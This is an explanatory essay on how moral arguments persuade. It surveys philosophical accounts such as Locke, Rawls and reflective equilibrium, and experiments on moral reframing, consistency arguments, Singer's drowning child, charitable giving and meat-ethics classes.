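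In a single conversation, the second and third explanations are hard to tell apart. Suppose B hears that the shops will be fine and answers, "But I'd still have trouble visiting my mother." B may have been worried about this all along, or may have thought of it just now because the first objection had failed. The best way to find out is to ask for all of B's reasons, and how much each one matters, before offering any evidence. If the visits were at the top of B's list, the campaigner should talk about buses. If they were not on the list, and B raises a new objection each time the campaigner answers the last one, more facts are unlikely to help.

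## Arguing from values the other person already holds

Resident B still opposed the congestion charge after learning that it wouldn't harm the shops, because B cares far more about moving freely around the city. It is usually easier for a campaigner to argue that the charge serves this value than to make B care less about it. If the charge keeps some cars out of the centre, the buses and the remaining drivers will move faster, and B may find the city easier to get around.

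An argument of this kind has a simple form:

1. The listener values something.
2. The disputed position would serve that value.
3. So the listener has a reason to favour the position.

B already values free movement but doubts that the charge would increase it, and that doubt is a belief about traffic. Suppose the campaigner shows that the charge clears the roads, and B's belief about its effect on free movement rises from -0.4 to +0.2. Because B gives free movement a weight of 6, the total rises from -1.3 to +2.3. B now supports the charge, though none of B's weights have changed. Arguing from a listener's values is therefore often a way of correcting a belief.

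The argument fails if the speaker is wrong about what the listener values or about what the position would do. Even if the speaker is right about both, the listener may have stronger reasons on the other side. And whether a position serves a value sometimes depends partly on what we take the value to include, as well as on the facts. For example, people who define loyalty differently may disagree about whether letting same-sex couples marry is a form of loyalty to fellow citizens.

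### Locke's *ad hominem* argument

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke listed this way of arguing among four that people use to win assent. The method was "to press a man with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions". Locke said it was already called *argumentum ad hominem*, Latin for "argument to the person".

Today "ad hominem" usually means an attack on an opponent's character. The philosopher David Hitchcock, in *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?*, traces an older sense to Aristotle, who distinguished proving something absolutely from proving it to a particular person. By the seventeenth century, logic textbooks used the Latin phrase for any argument from an opponent's concessions. Galileo used it for arguments whose premises the opponent accepted and the arguer did not. The modern sense became standard in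 textbooks only in the first half of the twentieth century.

According to Hitchcock, a person who faces an *ad hominem* argument in the old sense can accept the conclusion, take back the concession, or deny that the conclusion follows. B could support the charge, as the campaigner hopes, or decide that free movement matters less than B had said, or deny that the charge would clear the roads.

Locke had a low opinion of such arguments. If someone shows me that I am wrong, he wrote, it does not follow that they are right. He thought only arguments from evidence about the matter itself bring us closer to knowledge. Hitchcock defends this kind of argument, the *ad hominem*, as legitimate but agrees that it proves little, since it gives no support to the conclusion for anyone who rejects the premises. According to Hitchcock, the first logician to call it a fallacy was Richard Whately, in the 1820s,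 and Whately objected only to presenting it as absolute proof.

This limitation matters a great deal in a dispute about what caused an illness, because the patient's principles have no bearing on the answer. It matters less when the question is whether B has a reason to favour a charge, because B's values help determine what reasons B has. A moral realist would find this less satisfying, since a correct deduction from a mistaken moral value may lead to another mistake.

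### Reasoning from conjecture

The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) gave arguments from other people's premises a role in politics. He wanted to know how citizens with different religions and philosophies could justify laws to one another. *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997) argues that on the most basic political questions they should offer public reasons, which appeal to political values, such as freedom of religion and the equality of women, that all of them can share as free and equal citizens.

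Some citizens hold doctrines that seem to reject this political arrangement. A believer may ask why they should set aside what they regard as God's law when they vote, and an appeal to shared political values will not persuade someone who ranks those values far below salvation. For such cases, Rawls proposed reasoning from conjecture. The speaker argues from what they believe the listener's doctrine to be, tries to show that it supports the arrangement, and says openly that they do not share the doctrine.

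Suppose a man wants the state to punish heresy because he thinks nothing matters more than true faith. A secular neighbour might reply, "I don't share your religion, but as I understand it, God wants people to believe freely. If so, how can a prison sentence give Him what He wants?" The neighbour can argue this way without accepting any of the man's beliefs about God. If the man agrees with the description of his faith, he has a reason of his own to oppose the punishment. If he doesn't, the neighbour has misjudged his beliefs and needs a different argument.

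The legal philosopher Micah Schwartzman has developed Rawls's idea as a way of arguing with at least some citizens who reject public reason. He defends it against the worries that it is insincere, that it is culturally imperialist, and that outsiders lack the authority to interpret other people's doctrines. The last worry also matters for persuasion, because the neighbour has probably read less scripture than the man who wants to punish heretics, and the man may reasonably doubt an outsider's account of it. A fellow believer could make the same argument with a better chance of success.

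Rawls did not think a society could be justified to its members entirely in this way. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, he says that giving justifications to particular people and groups "here and there until all are covered" is not public justification. For example, a campaigner for the congestion charge might win over A by talking about trade, B by talking about traffic, and a third resident by talking about the stewardship of God's creation. All three would then support the charge, but they would share no standard for deciding how high it should be or whom to exempt.

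### The moral foundations behind the experiments

To test arguments from other people's values, psychologists first need to know what those values are. Most have relied on Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed partly from surveys of thousands of people around the world. It groups moral concerns under five headings:

- **Care:** protecting others from harm.
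- **Fairness:** justice, equal treatment and returning favours.
- **Loyalty:** standing by one's family, country or other group.
- **Authority:** respecting leaders, rules and traditions.
- **Purity:** keeping body and soul free of what is degrading or disgusting.

In these surveys, American liberals endorsed care and fairness more strongly than conservatives did, and loyalty, authority and purity less strongly. Researchers often call the last three "binding" values because they hold groups together.

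These comparisons are between groups, so they do not imply that a typical conservative cares more about purity than about protecting people from harm. Similarly, Norwegians can ski more than Italians do and still walk more than they ski. Many designers of political messages have nonetheless treated the binding values as the ones to use on conservatives.

### What people write and what persuades

The best-known experiments on moral reframing are in *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), by the psychologist Matthew Feinberg and the sociologist Robb Willer. They suspected that people arguing about politics appeal to their own values even when trying to convince someone with different ones.

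In the first study, researchers asked 93 liberals who supported same-sex marriage to write a few sentences that would convince conservative opponents, and offered the successful writers a chance to win $50. Research assistants judged which values each argument appealed to. Of the 93 arguments, 69 appealed to care or fairness, as in "Why would we punish these people for being born a certain way?" Only 8 appealed to loyalty, authority or purity, and 32 contradicted one of those values, for instance by telling religious readers that their faith should play no part in the law. In the second study, 84 conservatives had to write arguments to convince liberals that English should be the official language of the United States. Of these arguments, 59 appealed to conservative values and only 7 to liberal ones.

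The participants were better at recognising a reframed argument than at writing one. In a follow-up, Feinberg and Willer showed people two arguments for their own side and asked which was more likely to persuade opponents. Sixty-four percent of liberals and 85 percent of conservatives chose the reframed argument, but 20 percent of those liberals and 6 percent of those conservatives said they still would not use it. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, surveyed American liberals and traced such reluctance to concerns about integrity. Selterman, Welker and Duong (2025), in *Moral reframing accuracy is enhanced through an educational intervention*, report that an educational programme made people more accurate at moral reframing.

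Feinberg and Willer's other four experiments tested whether reframed arguments persuade. Participants read a short article and rated how much they agreed with several statements on a scale from 1 to 5. For conservatives, the researchers presented national health care as a matter of purity, arguing that a country with many uninsured people has more infected and diseased people. They presented same-sex marriage as a matter of loyalty, describing same-sex couples as proud and patriotic Americans. For liberals, they argued that the military helps disadvantaged people escape poverty, and that making English the official language would help immigrants find better jobs and face less discrimination.

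| Position | Audience | Value in the reframed article | What the comparison group read | Difference in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act | Conservatives | Purity | Article about fairness | 0.38 |
| High military spending | Liberals | Fairness | Article about loyalty and authority | 0.52 |
| Same-sex marriage | Conservatives | Loyalty | Article about fairness | 0.58 |
| Same-sex marriage | Conservatives | Loyalty | Article about skiing | 0.52 |
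| Official English | Liberals | Fairness | Article about neckties | 0.42 |

The comparison with the skiing article matters because the usual fairness argument might have annoyed conservatives and made the loyalty argument look good by comparison. Feinberg and Willer found no sign of this. Conservatives who read about fairness supported same-sex marriage about as much as those who read about skiing, so the fairness argument seems to have had no effect on their support.

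Half a point on a five-point scale is a large effect for one short article, but the estimates are imprecise. For same-sex marriage, the gain over the skiing article could plausibly have been anything from 0.02 to 1.02 points. Participants also answered immediately after reading, so we do not know how long the effects lasted.

The "conservatives" in the table were not very conservative either. Feinberg and Willer estimated the effect for someone one standard deviation right of the average participant, and their samples leaned left. That person would have scored about 4.7 in the health care experiment and 4.9 in the marriage experiment, on a scale where 4 meant moderate and 7 meant very conservative. The results are therefore better evidence about people slightly right of centre than about firm opponents.

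### Environmental messages and the failed replications

Environmental protection seemed ideal for moral reframing because advocates had usually defended it by talking about harm, leaving arguments about purity and patriotism largely unused. In an earlier experiment, Feinberg and Willer found that an appeal to purity made conservatives more supportive of environmental laws than an appeal to harm did. Another team reported that appeals to binding values made conservatives more likely to recycle, and that the effects persisted over 14 weeks. Wolsko and colleagues (2016), in *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, also found that messages based on binding values narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives.

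Later researchers have struggled to reproduce these results. Several preregistered their studies, meaning they published their plans before collecting data so they could not later choose whichever analysis gave the most favorable result.

Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023), in *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives’ Pro-Environmentalism?*, tested separate messages about loyalty, authority and purity on 705 American adults, after checking in a pilot study that readers recognised the intended value in each. None of the messages did better than an ordinary environmental message at narrowing the political gap in people's intentions to conserve or in their willingness to receive more information.

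In *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026) tried to replicate the experiment by Wolsko and colleagues. In two studies, appeals to conservative values did not close the gap between liberals and conservatives in environmental attitudes or intentions.

*Green and Good?* reports a preregistered experiment in which 715 American adults read climate messages with five different moral frames. The experiment measured each participant's own endorsement of the moral foundations instead of inferring their values from their politics. A matching frame still did not increase support for climate policy or make the message seem more effective, but a mismatched frame made it seem less effective.

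Moral reframing has a better record beyond environmental issues. *Framing Morality*, a systematic review of 57 experiments, concludes that moral appeals can change attitudes and behaviour, particularly when they fit the audience's ideological values. But it also found that non-moral appeals were often as persuasive or more so, and that moral appeals sometimes backfired among people who knew little about the issue or were ideologically resistant. A review of published experiments may also overstate the effect if journals prefer positive results, which is a good reason to give the preregistered failures extra weight. Moral reframing also did poorly in Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger chatbot experiments.

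### Finding out what a listener values

One explanation for the failures is that researchers have been appealing to the wrong values. *Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on climate messages with 3,455 participants. Most liberals and most conservatives named the same top moral value, care and compassion. Messages that appealed to a person's own top value modestly increased outcomes such as climate concern and support for climate policy across the political spectrum. Messages based on the wrong top value backfired among moderates and conservatives.

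Someone who talks to a conservative about purity, assuming that conservatives care about it, may therefore do worse than someone who talks about people getting hurt. Politics can be a rough guide to what a person values. In Feinberg and Willer's experiment on official English, participants ranked the five foundations. The correlation between how conservative they were and how low they ranked fairness was only 0.24, so political ideology accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in that ranking.

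*Green and Good?* and Reinero and colleagues disagree about whether matching a message to the individual helps, but they agree that a mismatch does damage. Even the favourable result for matching was modest. If most people put care first, a speaker may gain little by finding out each listener's top value, because an argument about care would suit most of them anyway.

Research on other kinds of tailoring suggests the same. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4 argue with about 3,700 Americans about immigration or about the role of teachers' personal views in the classroom. Some participants read a generic message, and others read one the model had tailored to them using information about their traits and beliefs. Both kinds of message changed attitudes, but the tailored ones were not clearly better, even though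 the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of 2 percentage points.

A speaker can learn a listener's values through conversation, without a questionnaire. *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla, Levine and Broockman, 2022) reports a field experiment with 1,034 voters and 52 canvassers for Planned Parenthood of Northern New England, which provides abortions and campaigns for access to them. The canvassers spoke with voters, listened for the moral values each one expressed, and then argued from those values.

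The conversations greatly increased people's interest in taking action, and there was some evidence that they changed attitudes to abortion policy. An earlier study of long canvassing conversations had found no effect on abortion attitudes. However, the experiment measured the effect of the whole conversation, which gave voters a patient listener as well as an argument built on their own values. The contrast with the earlier study suggests that the tailoring helped, but other differences between the two campaigns could also explain it.

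In *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026) looked for the same process in ordinary arguments. They studied Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to dispute it. A poster who changes their mind awards a symbol called a delta to the commenter who persuaded them. Using posts from 2013 to 2015, the researchers had a language model judge which of 19 values each participant expressed. The values come from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and include achievement and concern for all people.

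In one analysis, the researchers took 135 posts where at least one commenter had won a delta and at least one had not. They measured how far the values each commenter expressed were from the poster's. The distance in their opening exchange did not predict who would win a delta, but the distance over the whole conversation did. The odds of success were about 32 percent lower for each standard deviation increase in that distance. This fits the idea that successful commenters learn what the poster cares about and start to argue from it.

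The study is observational, so the result also fits other explanations. The distance measure for the whole conversation includes everything the poster wrote, so persuasion could have produced the alignment if posters began to echo the commenter after being won over. Successful conversations were also longer, averaging 3.8 comments compared with 2.6 for unsuccessful ones, and the researchers did not adjust for length because they thought it might be part of how alignment develops.

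A second analysis avoids the problem of echoing by using values that commenters had expressed in other discussions. Commenters were slightly less likely to succeed the further their usual values were from the poster's, with about 8 percent lower odds for each standard deviation of distance. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh found no sign that successful commenters departed further from their usual values than unsuccessful ones. People who change minds on the forum may mostly be arguing from values they share with the poster, which is easier than arguing from values they do not hold.

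### What a reframed message might be doing

If a reframed message persuades someone, it may have given them a new reason, as when B learns that the charge will speed up the buses. Arguments of this form are meant to work this way, and in the expectancy-value model this counts as a change in belief.

It may instead have made one value more salient, so that the listener has it more in mind while judging. Suppose a speaker tells B nothing new about the charge but talks at length about children with asthma. If this raises the weight B gives to clean air from 2 to 5, B's score goes from -1.3 to +0.2, and B supports the charge without changing any beliefs. This effect might fade once B thinks about something else.

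Or the message may have worked mainly because the value it named signalled that the speaker belongs to the listener's group. When a speaker talks warmly about the flag, a patriotic listener may conclude that the speaker is like them, and either trust the speaker's claims more or simply follow the speaker's lead.

Feinberg and Willer found some evidence that their messages supplied reasons. In the military experiment, they asked participants whether the military reduces inequality. Liberals who had read the fairness article agreed 0.63 points more on the five-point scale, and a statistical analysis suggested that this belief accounted for their greater support for military spending. But the analysis cannot establish that the belief came first, because people who warmed to the military for another reason may also start to think better of its effect on inequality.

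In the experiment on official English, the article seems to have changed what readers who cared most about fairness thought it required, rather than only making fairness more salient. These readers were also the most opposed to making English the official language. If the article had only brought fairness to mind, it should have strengthened their opposition, assuming they opposed the policy partly because it seemed unfair. Instead, their support rose by about half a point, while support among people who cared less about fairness did not measurably change.

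None of this rules out the group signal as an explanation. A liberal who reads an article about poverty and inequality may guess that a fellow liberal wrote it, and so believe its claims about the military. That would raise the measured belief just as a good argument would. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give people the same text under the names of different authors, one from each side. Feinberg and Willer varied the article's values but not its author's identity. Argyle and colleagues avoided explicit cues about the speaker's group, and their messages still moved people by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, so persuasion does not require such cues. But tailoring had no clear added effect in those experiments, so they cannot explain how tailoring works when it does.

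These explanations are even harder to separate in the canvassing and Reddit studies. A canvasser who listens to a voter and then mentions the voter's concern for family may be giving a reason, bringing family to mind and showing fellow feeling in the same sentence.

The environmental replications may have failed because the messages invoked values without explaining how a policy would serve them. Kim and colleagues concluded that simply adding binding values to an environmental message may not help. A reader who hears that protecting nature is patriotic learns little about what a particular policy would do. A claim about traffic changed B's mind, and a leaflet that said the charge would promote freedom without explaining how would have given B no reason to reconsider. This explanation is a conjecture, since none of these studies compared a message that explained the connection between policy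 and value with one that merely asserted it.

### When an attitude becomes a moral one

A moral argument can succeed and still make further agreement harder. *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* (Kodapanakkal et al., 2022) reports three experiments with a total of 4,756 American adults. Participants read messages opposing either crime surveillance systems or hiring algorithms, both presented as new technologies. Some messages gave moral objections and others gave non-moral ones, and the researchers compared the effects of each with a control group.

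Both kinds of message persuaded people. But the moral messages also made people see their view of the technology more as a matter of right and wrong, while the non-moral messages had the opposite effect. People who read a moral message were also less willing to compromise, both in what they said and in how they behaved. Exploratory analyses suggested that anger and disgust may drive this moralization, while thinking of the technologies as expensive may reduce it.

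The side effect is a particular problem for moral reframing, because people often recommend the technique as a way to bring political opponents together. If a campaign persuades some conservatives that same-sex marriage is a matter of loyalty, these new supporters may be harder to bargain with, and those it fails to convince may oppose same-sex marriage more strongly. *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* did not test this directly, since its messages concerned technologies that people were unlikely to have fought over for years. Feinberg and Willer cite related work by the political scientist Morgan Marietta, who found that presenting a political issue as sacred makes people reason in absolutes and take more extreme positions.

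Leaving morality out of an argument can make it less persuasive. *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages* (Luttrell et al., 2019) found that when people's attitudes already rested on moral concerns, a moral argument against them was more persuasive than a non-moral one. The non-moral argument was more persuasive when the attitudes had less of a moral basis. A moral argument may therefore work better than a non-moral one on the people whose moral attitudes most obstruct a compromise.

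B's objection to the congestion charge was mostly about getting around the city, so the campaigner can talk about journey times. If B supports the charge because it saves ten minutes on the bus, B can still consider a lower fee or an exemption for nurses on night shifts. But if the campaigner instead persuades B that drivers are violating everyone else's right to the streets, B may support the charge more passionately and see any exemption as a betrayal.

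## Showing that a person's own values or judgments conflict

The campaigner used B's love of free movement to argue for a charge that B had opposed. A speaker can also argue that a listener's own views conflict, so the listener can't consistently hold them all. Such a consistency argument needs no premise from the speaker's own morality. But it shows only that at least one view has to change, and the listener may change a different one from the one the speaker had in mind.

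### How a consistency argument works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example of Stevenson's in which Smith disapproves of policies that weaken people's sense of independence but thinks unemployment payments are a good policy. Jones argues that the payments would weaken people's sense of independence. If Smith believes this, Smith now accepts three statements:

1. Policies that weaken people's sense of independence are bad (a principle).
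2. Unemployment payments weaken people's sense of independence (a factual link).
3. Unemployment payments are a good policy (a judgment about a case).

If "good" and "bad" mean good and bad overall, any two of these statements imply that the third is false. Smith may have held the principle and the judgment for years without trouble because nothing connected them until Jones supplied the link.

Sometimes the listener already knows every fact the argument needs. In another of Stevenson's examples, a man says it is always wrong to break a promise, and a friend points out that he regards many broken promises "without the least disapproval". Stevenson thought the man would have to reject the friend's claim or give up his own. Most likely he would qualify his claim and say that most broken promises are wrong.

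Suppose the friend has a particular case in mind. The man promised to help someone move house, stayed at home because his daughter fell ill, and thinks he did the right thing. He has five ways out:

- He can give up the principle and stop thinking that breaking a promise is wrong in itself.
- He can qualify the principle by adding "except in an emergency".
- He can change his judgment about the case and decide that he should have gone.
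- He can deny the factual link. Perhaps he only said that he would try to come, and so never promised.
- He can live with the conflict, admitting that his views don't fit together and carrying on as before.

Qualifying the principle is often the right response, and it usually requires giving up the least. But someone who adds an exception for every counterexample will end up with a list of his own judgments, which nobody could use to criticise any of them.

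Logic requires the man to change something but doesn't determine what. If we treat his three views as beliefs and assign a probability to each, the probabilities should add up to no more than 2, because at least one of the views must be false. If he starts out 90 percent sure of each, they add up to 2.7. He could make them consistent by lowering his confidence in the principle alone to 20 percent, or in all three views to about 67 percent.

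A speaker who points out a conflict cannot control how the listener resolves it. A vegetarian might tell a dog lover that pigs are as intelligent as dogs, hoping that she will stop eating pork. She may stop, but she may also decide that intelligence was never the reason she cared about dogs, or even that she has been too sentimental about them. People tend to keep the view they are surest of, so a speaker does best when the judgment he wants to change is the one the listener holds most weakly. Someone like the fanatic imagined by the British philosopher R. M. Hare has no conflict to expose, because he accepts every consequence of his principle.

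### Conflicts between two values

Someone who values both liberty and equality may find that liberty gives her a reason to vote one way on an inheritance tax and equality a reason to vote the other. She has made no mistake, because both can matter, and other policies may serve both. She has to decide which matters more here, or how much of one to give up for the other. Resident B did the same in putting free movement well ahead of clean air.

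Speakers often present a trade-off like this as a contradiction. "You say you believe in equality, but you oppose this tax" shows an inconsistency only if the listener believes equality always outweighs everything else, and hardly anyone believes that. She can reply that she does believe in equality and has weighed it against other considerations.

Her trade-offs can still be inconsistent. Suppose she supports compulsory seat belts because saving lives matters more than a small loss of freedom, but opposes compulsory motorcycle helmets as an attack on freedom. She ranks the same two values differently in each case, so she needs some difference between the cases to explain why.

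### Reflective equilibrium and comparing like cases

In 1955, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman described a way to deal with such conflicts. He was writing about inductive reasoning, in which we draw conclusions about things we haven't observed from things we have. He thought we justify rules of reasoning and particular inferences together. We amend a rule if it leads to an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend.

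In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls applied this method to principles of justice and called its end point reflective equilibrium. A person starts with the moral judgments they are most confident about, looks for principles that would explain them, and adjusts both until they fit. The man who broke his promise might settle on the principle that promises bind us except in emergencies, then find that it excuses him in a case where he still feels he did wrong, so he would have to adjust again. In a more demanding version, called wide reflective equilibrium, he would also consider rival moral theories, the arguments for them, and his beliefs about people and society.

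Reflective equilibrium is a standard for one person's views. Two people who begin with different judgments may each reach an equilibrium and still disagree, and then neither can accuse the other of inconsistency.

People seldom state a principle in everyday arguments, and the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar (2012) argued that people often reason without one. In what they call moral consistency reasoning, a person compares two cases directly. She notices that she condemns an act in one case and accepts it in the other, although the two seem alike in every way that matters morally. She must then find a morally relevant difference or change one of her judgments.

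Not every difference between two cases justifies judging them differently. Someone who supports seat belt laws but opposes helmet laws might say that a motorcyclist without a helmet endangers only himself. But a driver alone in a car without a seat belt also endangers only himself, so this cannot explain her judgments unless she changes her mind about seat belts. Any difference she proposes must also hold up in other cases, and testing it may lead her to revise views that nobody had questioned.

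In *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern*, Schwitzgebel (2025) traces a version of this reasoning to the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi, who urged people to extend the concern they feel for those nearby to people further away.

How well pointing out a conflict works depends on how steady the person's starting judgments are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, people's judgments about imaginary cases, even those of professional philosophers, change with arbitrary details such as the order of the cases. A speaker who chooses which case comes first may therefore influence which judgment the listener treats as fixed. Campbell and Kumar are more optimistic. They see consistency reasoning as a good way to handle clashes between quick emotional reactions and slower reflection, and have since argued that it helped bring about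 moral progress. Critics reply that the historical and psychological evidence does not establish this.

### Singer's drowning child

The best-known modern example comes from the philosopher Peter Singer's essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). You walk past a shallow pond and see a child drowning. You could wade in and pull the child out, but your clothes would get muddy. Nearly everyone agrees that you ought to save the child.

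Singer explained this judgment with the principle that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. He added that people in poor countries die for lack of food, shelter and medical care, and that people in rich countries can prevent some of these deaths by giving up things they don't need. It follows that people in rich countries ought to give, and that spending the money on new clothes instead is wrong. Most people start out believing that such giving is generous but optional, so they have to either give up that belief or reject part of the argument.

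Hardly anyone gives up the judgment about the pond. Those who resist the conclusion usually look for a difference between the two cases or reject the principle.

One obvious difference is distance. Singer replied that distance may make it harder to know what help someone needs, but does not in itself make their suffering matter less. Another is that you are alone at the pond, while millions of people could give to charity. But if other people were standing around the pond doing nothing, you would still have to wade in. A critic can answer that you might then have to do only your fair share, though this seems harsh if there is only one child and nobody else helps.

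A more troublesome difference is that the pond requires only one rescue. After you have paid to save one distant child, there is another, and Singer's principle requires you to keep giving until you would lose something of comparable importance. Many philosophers are more confident that morality does not require this much than they are of the principle, so they reject the principle and look for a weaker one that still covers the pond. Singer himself offered a weaker version, which requires people to give up only what is not morally significant, but he thought even this would require a great change in how they live.

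The listener can also dispute the factual link. A rescuer can see that the child is safe, whereas a donor has to trust that the money reached someone and did some good. Saving a life by donating also costs more than a set of clothes. *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2015 estimate that preventing one death from malaria costs about $3,340. The higher cost makes the two cases less alike than they first seem, but it does not refute Singer, since most people would probably say you should ruin a very expensive watch to save the child.

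The forum post *Advocating for factual advocacy* suggested that the drowning child argument persuades readers mainly by teaching them that they can save a life for a modest sum, and not through its moral reasoning. The argument would then work like the corrections of belief described earlier. The writer withdrew the suggestion a year later because most people already underestimate the cost of saving a life in a poor country, so learning the true cost should make them less willing to give.

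### Testing arguments for charity

For several years, experiments suggested that philosophical arguments did not increase charitable donations. *Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022) reports four experiments in which people read an argument for giving, a story about a child whose life had improved because of donations, both, or a control text, such as a passage from a school physics book. Schwitzgebel writes in Nautilus that the stories raised donations above the control level but the arguments never did.

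Schwitzgebel wondered whether he and his colleagues had simply written poor arguments, so he and the psychologist Fiery Cushman offered $1,000 for one that worked. They planned to test the 20 most promising entries, which had to be fairly dry and could not rely heavily on stories or emotion. In June 2020, *Contest Winner! A Philosophical Argument That Effectively Convinces Research Participants to Donate* reported that one had succeeded.

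Singer and the philosopher Matthew Lindauer wrote the winning entry, which compares similar cases. They describe trachoma, an infection that slowly blinds children in poor countries, and say that a donation of as little as $25 can prevent someone from going blind. They then ask readers how much they would pay to save their own child's sight. Someone who would pay $25,000 for their own child but won't give $25 for a stranger's is treating the stranger's child as less than a thousandth as important. The argument allows parents to favour their own children, so the easiest reply, that parents may do this, doesn't answer it.

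Lindauer and colleagues tested a version of the drowning child case, along with an argument that our preference for nearby victims is a leftover of evolution and deserves no moral weight. The final sample was 975 American adults. Participants had a chance of winning $100 and said in advance how much of it they would give to a charity working on global poverty. Those who read nothing beforehand promised $35.66 on average, compared with $41.83 for those who read the argument and $45.51 for those who saw an emotional appeal with a picture of one needy child. The difference between the two appeals could be due to chance, and combining them did not clearly help.

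The evidence that the argument worked is fairly weak. The researchers tested only for an increase, and if they had also tested for a decrease, their main comparison would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. People also find it easier to promise money they will probably never win.

Singer intended the argument to convince people that they had a duty to help, but it had no detectable effect on that belief. Participants who had read the argument rated their moral responsibility to help children in severe poverty at 3.34 on average, and the control group rated theirs at 3.28, a difference well within chance. Perhaps most people already accepted some responsibility and the argument prompted them to act on it. Participants completed the experiment in one sitting, so it cannot show how long the effect lasted.

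Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025), in *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, ran three preregistered experiments on donations to a programme that gives cash to poor people. A Singer-style argument, facts about the programme's results, and a recipient's own story all raised donations, and the story raised them most. The researchers then varied the facts, and people gave about as much after reading that the programme barely helped as after reading that it was highly effective. This counts against the idea that people give because they have learned how much good their money can do, since they seem to have noticed that there were figures without using them.

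### Teaching the ethics of eating meat

Schwitzgebel had another reason to doubt that moral arguments change behaviour. In his earlier research with Joshua Rust, philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is morally bad, but they reported eating about as much of it. Many seemed to tolerate the conflict between their moral judgment and their behaviour.

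Singer and the philosopher Brad Cokelet expected students to be different. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, they and Schwitzgebel tested this by dividing 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside, between two lessons. One group read an article by the philosopher James Rachels and discussed it for 50 minutes. Rachels argues that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering that factory farms cause. He starts from the common belief that it is wrong to cause great suffering for a small benefit, and asks readers to apply it to what they eat. The other group read and discussed an article by Singer on giving to charity. Students could also watch a video on their topic.

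About a week later, 43 percent of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the others. The researchers also checked campus food receipts for 495 students and found that the meat group bought slightly less meat for at least several weeks afterward.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the experiment with 730 students. All of them studied Rachels's article, and about half also watched a film with footage from factory farms during the class. Before the lessons, 37 percent thought that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, and afterwards 54 percent did. The film made no measurable difference to their opinions. Here are the results for food purchases:

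| Experiment | Group | Purchases with meat, before | Purchases with meat, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Meat lesson | 28.1% | 24.8% |
| Original | Charity lesson | 27.9% | 28.7% |
| Repeat | Meat lesson with film | 29.6% | 20.9% |
| Repeat | Meat lesson without film | 29.8% | 25.1% |
| Repeat | Students not on the courses | 30.7% | 30.4% |

The lesson without the film is the fairest test of the argument, but it also has the weakest evidence. The fall in meat purchases was barely statistically significant, and the receipts in the repeat came from only 113 of the 730 students. In the original experiment, vegetarians led all the meat discussions, so students may have been following their example. In the repeat, most teachers ate meat, and their students still bought less of it afterwards.

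It is unclear whether the students ate less meat because they had changed their minds about it. In the original experiment, the correlation between believing that factory-farmed meat is unethical and buying less meat was only 0.13, so opinions accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in purchases. In the repeat, students who said that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical still bought meat in 20 percent of their purchases, compared with 26 percent for the rest. Almost nobody became a vegetarian. The lessons changed the students' judgment considerably but their behaviour only a little, and the researchers did not measure whether any underlying values changed.

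The charity lesson was less successful. Students who had read Singer were no more likely than the meat group to call spending large sums on luxuries unethical, and they were less likely to say they would avoid it. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the students may have resented the challenge or better understood how much they would have to give up. The second explanation is an example of running the argument backwards, because a student who sees what the principle requires has a new reason to doubt it.

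Other studies differ on how long a lesson can affect people's diets. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment by the economist Andrew Jalil and others in which some of 215 college students heard about the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of eating less of it. Meat fell from about 58 percent of those students' purchases to 54 percent, then returned almost to its old level within the academic year. The economists later reported that they had followed students for three years and found no such return.

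*Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem* summarises a meta-analysis of 41 randomised trials, which tested moral appeals among many other approaches. On average, they reduced consumption of meat and animal products by 0.07 standard deviations, which is very small. Jan (2025), one of two reviewers who criticised the analysis, objects in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"* to its handling of missing data, to guesswork in its estimates and to the exclusion of small studies. The less rigorous studies that the meta-analysis left out had found larger effects, so including them would probably have raised the average without making it more trustworthy.

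### Rokeach's value self-confrontation

In the late 1960s, the social psychologist Milton Rokeach tried to change people's values directly. He asked students at Michigan State University to rank 18 values, such as freedom, equality and a comfortable life, by importance. He then showed some of them the university's average ranking, which put freedom first and equality eleventh, and told them that students apparently cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's. He also showed them that supporters of civil rights ranked equality higher than opponents did, and invited them to compare their own rankings and views with these results. A control group only ranked the values.

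Over the following months, the students who had seen the results moved equality up their rankings, and they still ranked it higher more than a year later. Their attitudes to civil rights also became more favourable. Several months after the session, all the students received a letter, with nothing to connect it to the experiment, inviting them to join the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). More than twice as many responded from the group that had seen the results as from the control group.

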